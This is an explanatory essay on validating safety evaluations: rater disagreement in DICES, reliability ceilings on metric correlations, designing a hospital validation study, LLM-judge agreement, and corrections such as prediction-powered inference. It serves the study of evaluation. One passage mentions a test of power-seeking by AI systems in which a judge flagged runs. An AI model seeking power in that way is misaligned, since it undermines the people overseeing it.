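Most safety datasets have three to five labels per text, too few to show how much people disagree. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more in *DICES Dataset*. For one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers removed 19 careless raters, leaving 104 ratings per conversation. A rating counted as unsafe if the person answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems.

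The raters agreed poorly. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an agreement coefficient of 0.24 for the safety data, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The majority also disagreed with safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations only the experts saw a danger, and in 4% only the majority did. An evaluator who used the majority vote as ground truth would therefore approve many conversations that the experts would reject.

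Small panels are a further problem because, when agreement is close to chance, the majority vote depends largely on who happened to take part. If 55% of all possible raters would call a text unsafe, a random panel of five would still label it safe 41% of the time. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) makes the same point about judgements of creative writing.

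### Noise or a difference in values?

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used the DICES ratings to look for the causes of disagreement. They fitted a set of simple rules to each person's labels and compared these with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Under one rule, a conversation is unsafe if it presents false claims as true and the model responds kindly and changes the subject.

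Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because the user said something harmful, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's last reply. Better instructions and training should remove this kind of disagreement.

Other raters had understood the task but disagreed with the experts about cases the policy did not cover. When a user made an offensive remark and the chatbot changed the subject, the experts called the reply safe, but some raters thought the chatbot should have objected. The remedy is to decide what the policy should require in such cases and write that down.

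Oesterling and colleagues also found that groups of raters differed in ways they attribute to values. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot answered warmly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it. A ground-truth label set by majority vote over all raters does not show such differences.

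The evidence for group differences is weaker than the evidence for misunderstandings. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement* found that demographic traits did little to predict the safety ratings. With 350 conversations and many possible rules, some differences between groups will arise by chance. People of the same age and education can still hold different values. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from careless answers needs more work.

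Asking the same people to rate the same texts again would help separate stable differences between raters from noise. Suppose two raters' scores correlate at 0.24, and one rater's scores on two occasions correlate at 0.80. Roughly 24% of the variation then reflects what raters agree on, 56% reflects each person's stable view, and 20% is noise. If the scores from the two occasions correlated at only 0.30, noise would make up 70%. The gap between the occasions has to be long enough for people to forget their first answers.

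A rater who answers consistently may still have misunderstood the instructions, so the evaluator should next clarify them and ask again. Disagreement that remains after both steps probably reflects a difference in values or knowledge. Whether "5 g" is the same dose as "5 mg" has a right answer, and raters who dissent from it are mistaken. When raters disagree about whether a joke about religion is harmful, the evaluator should report how they divided, or state whose judgement the safety check is meant to follow.

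Sometimes a more specific question gives raters legitimate reasons to disagree. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), people rated how harmful generated images would be to themselves and, separately, to others. They agreed more about harm to others (0.658) than about harm to themselves (0.568), as we would expect if the same picture affects people differently.

### How unreliable ratings limit correlations

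Noise in the ratings limits how well any distance can appear to do. Treat each rating as a true value plus random error. The reliability of the ratings, R, is the share of their variation that comes from the true values, and the correlation between two similar raters estimates it. If the errors have nothing to do with the distance, then

observed correlation = correlation with the true values × √R.

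A distance that correlates perfectly with the true values can reach a correlation of at most √R with human ratings, where R is the reliability of those ratings. If a single rater's reliability is 0.6, the ceiling is √0.6, or 0.77. El Assadi and colleagues found agreement of 0.58 to 0.77 between annotators of sentence similarity, which implies ceilings of 0.76 to 0.88 for a single rater.

Averaging several raters cancels part of the error. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

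R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.6 and five raters, this is 3/3.4, or 0.88, and the ceiling rises to 0.94. The table compares this case with one where the raters agree as poorly as those in the DICES data.

| Raters averaged | Reliability if r = 0.6 | Ceiling | Reliability if r = 0.24 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

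Agreement among the five law students who rated simplified insurance texts for Beauchemin and colleagues was only 0.10. If all five rated every text, their average rating has a reliability of 0.36, which puts a ceiling of 0.60 on a metric's correlation with it. BERTScore's correlation of 0.46 was therefore closer to the maximum than it seems, but the multilingual encoder's 0.06 is still very low.

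Ratings can be reliable without being valid. By the same formula, the average of 104 DICES raters has a reliability of 0.97, but their majority disagreed with the experts on a third of the conversations. Adding more raters of the same kind would only measure their shared view more precisely.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) gives a starker case from SummEval, the collection of rated summaries on which Vasilyev and Bohannon tested encoders. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.613 to 0.628 with the average of the other four, which implies a reliability of about 0.82 for all five together. But the crowd's overall scores correlated at only 0.068 with the experts' overall scores, so a distance that predicted the crowd perfectly would have been almost useless for predicting the experts. Summary length barely correlated with the crowd's ratings, so it does not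 explain them.

### Ratings or comparisons?

Evaluators can ask people to rate each text on a scale or to compare texts with one another. Comparisons avoid the error that arises when some raters are stricter than others. A strict rater might give three texts 1, 2 and 3 and a lenient one might give them 3, 4 and 5, but both put the texts in the same order. Nam and colleagues' odd-one-out task uses comparisons.

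Comparing two texts can't show whether either is acceptable. A nurse may correctly judge a tenfold overdose less dangerous than a thousandfold one, even though both could kill. A safety check needs a threshold, so its ground truth has to include absolute judgements. Comparing every pair of 100 texts also takes 4,950 judgements per person, while rating each text takes only 100.

Side-by-side comparison and absolute scoring can be combined. Hosking and colleagues cite an earlier study, RankME, in which raters agreed most when they saw several outputs together and gave each an absolute score. Defining the points on the scale should also help. Wu and colleagues used the World Health Organization's definitions of harm severity so that physicians didn't each apply their own standard for "severe".

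### A validation study, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to use an embedding distance to check whether software has changed the meaning of drug instructions. A study to validate the distance could proceed as follows.

1. Name the construct as a question. Here it could be, "Would a nurse who follows the rewrite give the same drug, in the same dose, by the same route, at the same times, to the same patients?" Asking whether two instructions are "similar" would leave each rater to decide what counts.

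2. Choose judges who can answer it, such as practising nurses and pharmacists. Test them on pairs with known answers, show each pair to several of them separately, and repeat some pairs later. Compare doses and units by calculation. Hide the distance from the judges, because a score can sway even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists saw ratings of mammograms that they believed came from an AI. When the rating was wrong, the share that very experienced readers got right fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

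3. Include rare dangerous edits on purpose. If one rewrite in 1,000 is dangerous, finding 300 dangerous ones in ordinary traffic would mean reading about 300,000 rewrites. The evaluator therefore has to write most of them, covering negations, doses, weakened obligations and deleted warnings. Any real errors that the hospital has on record should go in as well, since invented errors may be easier or harder to detect.

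4. Match lexical overlap. Each original needs faithful rewrites and dangerous ones in both close and distant wording, as in Frias's test. Otherwise the result will mostly reflect how many words changed.

5. Hold out texts by other authors. Choose the encoder and the threshold on one set of texts, then test them once on texts by people who had no part in the first set. Frias's combination of cosine and word overlap failed a test of this kind.

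6. Run simple baselines on the same pairs, including length, style features and word overlap. A distance that does no better than these has not earned its place in the check.

7. Report the errors at the chosen threshold. The hospital needs to know what share of dangerous edits the check accepts and what share of faithful rewrites it rejects, separately for each kind of edit.

### How much zero misses can prove

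Suppose the check catches all 300 dangerous edits in the final test. If its true miss rate is p and the edits are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.00994.

A perfect score on 300 cases is therefore still compatible with a miss rate of about 1%. For n cases, the corresponding miss rate is about 3/n. If the hospital rewrites a million instructions and one in 1,000 rewrites is dangerous, a 1% miss rate would let through ten of the 1,000 dangerous rewrites.

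The upper limit on the miss rate is higher for each kind of edit than for all 300 cases together. With 75 cases each of negations, changed doses, weakened obligations and deleted warnings, the true miss rate for any one kind could still be as high as 3.9% after a perfect score. One miss among the 300 would raise the overall limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%, and the hospital would then need about 470 cases with no more than one miss to get back to 1%.

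These limits also hold only if each case provides new evidence. Ten versions of the same edit to each of 30 instructions make 300 pairs, but if the check catches one version, it will probably catch the other nine. In the extreme case, the check catches either all ten versions or none, so the hospital has effectively tested 30 cases and the upper limit is 9.5%.

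## What can replace or supplement a raw distance?

A raw distance depends only on the two texts, without the knowledge a nurse would use to judge which differences between two drug instructions could hurt a patient. The alternatives differ mainly in how much information they use about what people find meaningful and safety-relevant, and in what form.

| Option | Information about the construct | Main cost | Typical error |
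|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | None | Almost nothing | Misses small edits that matter |
| Learned distance | Pairs of texts with human labels | Hundreds or thousands of labels | Fails on differences that the labels did not cover |
| NLI model | A fixed definition of entailment | One or two model runs per pair | Fails on unfamiliar kinds of text |
| LLM judge | A criterion in words | One call to a language model per verdict, plus human labels to check it | Verdicts shift with the wording of the prompt |
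| Expert review | A criterion, plus professional knowledge | Skilled people's time | Oversights and disagreements |

### Distances learned from human labels

A learned distance gives some features of an embedding more weight than others, and human labels determine the weights. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites a 1986 finding by Nosofsky that geometric similarity can match human judgement very well once each dimension has a weight suited to the context. The simplest version is

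d(u, v) = √ Σₖ wₖ(uₖ − vₖ)².

Suppose an embedding has one dimension for wording and one for dose. A paraphrase differs from the original by 0.4 in wording and 0.1 in dose, and a dangerous rewrite differs by 0.1 in wording and 0.3 in dose. If both dimensions have a weight of 1, the distances are 0.41 for the paraphrase and 0.32 for the dangerous rewrite, which wrongly ranks the dangerous rewrite as closer to the original. If training raises the weight for dose to 9, the distances become 0.50 and 0.91, and the paraphrase ranks as closer.

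Reweighting works only if the embedding contains the difference in usable form, which seems doubtful for quantities. A more flexible method is to train a network to read both texts together. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained one on 1,000 pairs of responses that people had marked as equivalent or not. The network agreed with people on 78% of 100 new pairs, while GPT-4o and o1-mini did worse when prompted with the same question. The 95% interval is about 69% to 85%, and even 85% would be too low for a safety check. The network also has to process every pair separately, so it is slower than comparing embeddings.

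Simple labels are cheap to collect. In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), online participants made 50 similarity comparisons in about nine minutes for $2, so 1,000 comparisons would cost $40 at that rate. Judging longer responses takes more time. For *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025), 22 professional annotators each judged just over 100 pairs. This took them about 44 hours in total, or roughly a minute per judgement.

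Cheap labels may not measure what matters for safety, though. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), people choose which of two pairs of items seems more similar in meaning. Such choices are good for testing how well embeddings follow general similarity, but they contain little information about which differences are dangerous. A hospital would need labels for whether a nurse would act differently, and it would need them for every kind of edit it cares about. Cao's weights, for example, helped much less with double negatives and antonyms when he had learned them from simple negations.

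### NLI models

An evaluator can use an NLI model without providing labels, because the model is already trained to recognise entailment and contradiction. Checking whether each text entails the other can reveal an omission, but many harmless summaries also fail this check because they leave things out too.

Comparing a single pair takes little compute, but the total grows quickly when an evaluator compares many outputs with one another. A set of 1,000 outputs contains 499,500 pairs, so comparing each pair in both directions takes 999,000 runs.

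NLI models can fail badly on texts unlike their training data. *Functional Entropy* (2026) used one to group computer programs by meaning, but the model put nearly all of them in one group. A language model that judged whether two programs did the same thing produced more useful groups. In more than 93% of its groups with several members, all the programs gave the same results when run. On ordinary instructions, the NLI model in Frias's audit did well on one set of edits but performed near chance on another.

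Like any detector of false statements, an NLI model also does not measure severity. Its confidence reflects how clear the contradiction is, which may be unrelated to how harmful the error is.

### How well LLM judges agree with people on safety

An evaluator can give an LLM judge the hospital's exact question, including which differences to ignore. With instructions of this kind, GPT-4.1 came closer than the encoders to teachers' judgements in Nam and colleagues' study. Recent safety evaluations have also checked their judges against people, usually with Cohen's kappa:

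κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent 370 harmful requests to five language models, each in five wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each response was a refusal and whether it gave useful help with the harmful act (unsafe compliance). A human annotator labelled 185 of the responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. Agreement between the annotator and the judge, measured by kappa, was 0.86 for unsafe compliance and 0.91 for refusal. For unsafe compliance, kappa was 0.92 on English responses, 0.82 on Chinese ones and 0.81 on those that mixed the two languages.

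These are high figures, but they show agreement with only one person. A second annotator might have labeled some responses differently, as raters often do with safety labels. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed less well with Claude on another sample of 250 responses, with kappas of 0.67 and 0.65. One judge flagged 21 responses as unsafe and the other 19, so the overall rates were nearly the same. The two gave the same verdict on 95.2% of the responses, but of the 26 that at least one judge flagged, they agreed on only 14. Replacing one judge with the other would therefore barely change the estimated overall rate here, but it would greatly change which responses get blocked.

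For *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two experts scored 400 responses from models that choose actions for robots. GPT-5, the best of five LLM judges, had a kappa of 0.873 with the experts' consensus on tasks with a single image and 0.860 on tasks with a sequence of images. The other four ranged from 0.700 to 0.826. The two experts had a kappa of 0.980 with each other, so even the best judge was probably less reliable than a third expert would have been. The task was also easier than many safety checks, because the judge received a reference answer and the sample contained only responses in which the model had already chosen the right type of action, such as refusing or asking for clarification.

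High agreement with one prompt does not guarantee high agreement with every reasonable rewording of it. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same responses with each. Claude labeled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, depending on the prompt. Two prompts that differed only in surface wording gave 13.3% and 33.3%. But the rate for GPT-4.1's responses varied by only 2.1 percentage points across the 12 prompts.

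Most of the instability came from copyright requests, whose harmful rate varied by 39.6 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4. People may well disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so the definition leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Zhou and colleagues used the same judge model but had no copyright category, which may partly explain their better results. Zhang collected no human labels, so his experiment doesn't show which prompt produced the right judgments.

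A kappa therefore applies to the judge, prompt and kind of text used to measure it. The hospital should check its final prompt against human labels for its own instructions, and repeat the check whenever it changes the prompt or the model.

### Where to use experts

Experts can make the final decision on safety, but their time is too expensive to divide evenly among all outputs. Cui and colleagues concentrated that time on disputed answers. Five experts and GPT-6 Astra separately checked the 1,697 reference answers in the original dataset, and the experts and the model both approved 91% of them. The experts then rechecked the other 152 and revised or removed 136, so disagreement usually indicated a faulty answer.

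This arrangement can't find errors that the experts and the model both miss, because nobody rechecks answers that both approved. In a separate check, three more experts partly covered that gap by relabelling 320 examples without seeing the reference answers. Their majority agreed with the reference on the type of action in 94.0% of the single-image cases and 91.7% of the sequences. For rare dangers, a hospital should likewise send its experts some randomly chosen approved outputs along with the disputed ones.

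### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

The kappa an LLM judge needs before it can replace a person depends on how well people agree with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the LLM with individual human annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

Suppose three nurses label 100 rewrites. The test leaves out nurse A and compares how well nurse A and the LLM agree with the other two nurses on each rewrite. Suppose they tie on 80 rewrites, the LLM does better on 12 and nurse A does better on 8. The LLM is at least as good as nurse A on 92% of the rewrites, and nurse A is at least as good as the LLM on 88%. Because human labels cost more, the test subtracts an allowance from the nurse's figure. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for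 skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. With the expert allowance, the LLM beats nurse A if 0.92 is significantly higher than 0.88 − 0.2, or 0.68, which it is. The test repeats this comparison for the other two nurses, correcting for multiple comparisons. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of the nurses.

The logic is sensible because it doesn't require the LLM to agree with people better than they agree with one another. But the basic version can be unsafe when dangerous cases are rare. Suppose only two of the 100 rewrites are dangerous, all three nurses catch both, and an LLM labels everything safe. The LLM ties with each nurse on 98 rewrites and loses on two. Its score of 0.98 is well above the required 0.8 (1.00 − 0.2), so it passes despite missing both dangerous rewrites. Calderon and colleagues propose a modification for unbalanced labels, and a safety evaluator should use it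 or test the dangerous cases separately.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the LLM's label, and measures how the agreement among the three changes. The LLM passes if the test can rule out that agreement falls by more than a tenth of the existing human disagreement. Because the test corrects agreement for chance, it would reject the LLM that labels everything safe. The nurses agree perfectly, so their agreement coefficient is 1, and replacing one of them with that LLM lowers it to about 0.5.

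Across 18 LLMs and 20 datasets, 35% of the LLM-dataset pairs passed with a standard step-by-step reasoning prompt, and 47% passed when each LLM used its best prompting method. On the DICES safety conversations, four LLMs passed overall, but only one, Gemma-3-12B, also passed within every demographic group. Omar and colleagues point out that the test can't detect errors that the LLM shares with the human annotators. This is a serious limit for DICES, because the majority of raters missed many of the dangers that the experts saw, and an LLM could pass by missing the same ones.

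### Correcting a cheap score with a few human labels

Evaluators sometimes only need to know how common a problem is. They can then keep a cheap, imperfect proxy and use a small human-labelled sample to correct it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call this *Prediction-Powered Inference*, or PPI. The estimate is

rate = proxy's rate on the large set + (human rate − proxy's rate on the labelled sample).

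Suppose an embedding distance with a threshold flags 2% of 10,000 outputs. People label another 500 outputs, drawn at random from the same source. The distance flags 10 of these (2%), while people find 15 unsafe (3%). The corrected estimate of the unsafe rate adds the difference between these two rates to the original 2%, giving 2% + (3% − 2%) = 3%.

The 95% interval around it is

± 1.96 √(σ²₁/n + σ²₂/N),

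where n is 500, N is 10,000, σ²₁ is the variance of the difference between the proxy's label and the human one, and σ²₂ is the variance of the proxy's labels. The interval therefore depends on whether the ten flags and the 15 unsafe outputs are the same texts.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| PPI, if people find all ten flagged outputs unsafe | 2.1% to 3.9% |
| PPI, if people find none of the ten unsafe | 1.0% to 5.0% |
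| The 500 human labels alone | 1.5% to 4.5% |

These intervals are rough because so few outputs are unsafe, but they show how the proxy affects precision. A proxy can narrow the interval, but a bad one makes it wider than using the labels alone. Here PPI helps only if people confirm at least six of the ten flags. Even in the best case, 91% of the variance comes from the 500 labelled outputs, so running the proxy on a million outputs would narrow the interval only from ±0.91 to ±0.87 points. Labelling 500 more would narrow it to about ±0.7.

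A later version, *PPI++* (2023), gives a poor proxy less weight, and its developers state that it always improves on human labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only for large samples, because the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the same few labels. For bell-shaped data, the proxy improves the estimate only if its correlation with the human labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.04 for 500. The threshold differs for rare yes-or-no labels, but a weak proxy can still make the estimate worse when there are very few labels.

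An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, uses the judge's error rates:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe outputs that it passes. *SysAdmin* (2026) applied this kind of correction to a test of power-seeking by AI systems. An LLM judge had flagged 51 runs across 2,800 tasks. The correction matters most when flags are rare. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless runs, 2,800 harmless runs would produce 56 flags.

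Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. With Rogan–Gladen, an evaluator can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for other models, but this is risky because the rates can differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model's biology answers and 1.38 for another's. In one comparison, reusing the error rates led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse. The hospital should therefore label a sample of outputs from each model it compares.

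To certify that a system's rate of unsafe outputs is below a limit, *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calculates the share of outputs the judge would flag at that limit, then sets a stricter threshold to allow for uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the judge catches 90% of unsafe outputs but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. At the limit, it would flag 0.05 + (0.90 − 0.05) × 0.05 = 9.25% of all outputs. If the evaluator estimated the judge's error rates from 25 unsafe and 475 safe outputs, the method would certify the system only if the judge flagged less than about 7.5% of 10,000 new ones, which corresponds to a true unsafe rate of about 3%. Most of this safety margin comes from uncertainty about how often the judge wrongly flags safe outputs.

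None of these corrections shows which outputs are unsafe. In the first example, an estimated 300 of the 10,000 outputs are unsafe but the distance flagged only 200, so at least 100 remain unflagged. The labelled sample may also miss very rare dangers.

### Suitable uses of a raw distance

A raw distance is still a reasonable way to organise texts when a mistake only wastes some reading time and a person or a more exact check makes the decision.

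Embedding distances are useful for finding near-duplicates, because an encoder can quickly select the most similar pairs from a large collection, including pairs with few words in common. But it will also select "withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug", so software should not delete either text based on distance alone. A program can first compare the numbers and units, and an NLI model or an LLM judge can check whether one text reverses the other's meaning. The evaluator then has to read a random sample of the pairs marked for deletion and count how many differ in a way that matters.

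Evaluators can also use distances to group outputs, so that people don't have to read thousands of them in random order. *Functional Entropy* measures purity, the share of groups whose members belong together. Purity doesn't measure whether equivalent outputs ended up in different groups, so readers should also compare some outputs across groups. They should not treat one output as representative of its group, because a group of paraphrases may also contain an output with the opposite meaning.

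The third use is choosing a varied sample for review. The evaluator starts with any output, then repeatedly adds the one that is farthest from everything already selected. Reviewers then avoid reading the same answer many times and tend to see unusual outputs early. They can check whether the variety is useful by comparing how many different problems they find in this sample and in a random sample of the same size. An output that reverses another's meaning but has nearly the same embedding will probably be selected late, if at all.

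A varied sample can't show how common a problem is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are unusual, ten of those are unsafe, and all the ordinary outputs are safe. A varied sample of 40 might include all 20 unusual outputs, so 25% of it would be unsafe, compared with 1% of the whole set. Standard PPI would not correct this, because it assumes that the labelled outputs come from the same distribution as the rest. The evaluator needs a separate random sample to estimate the rate.
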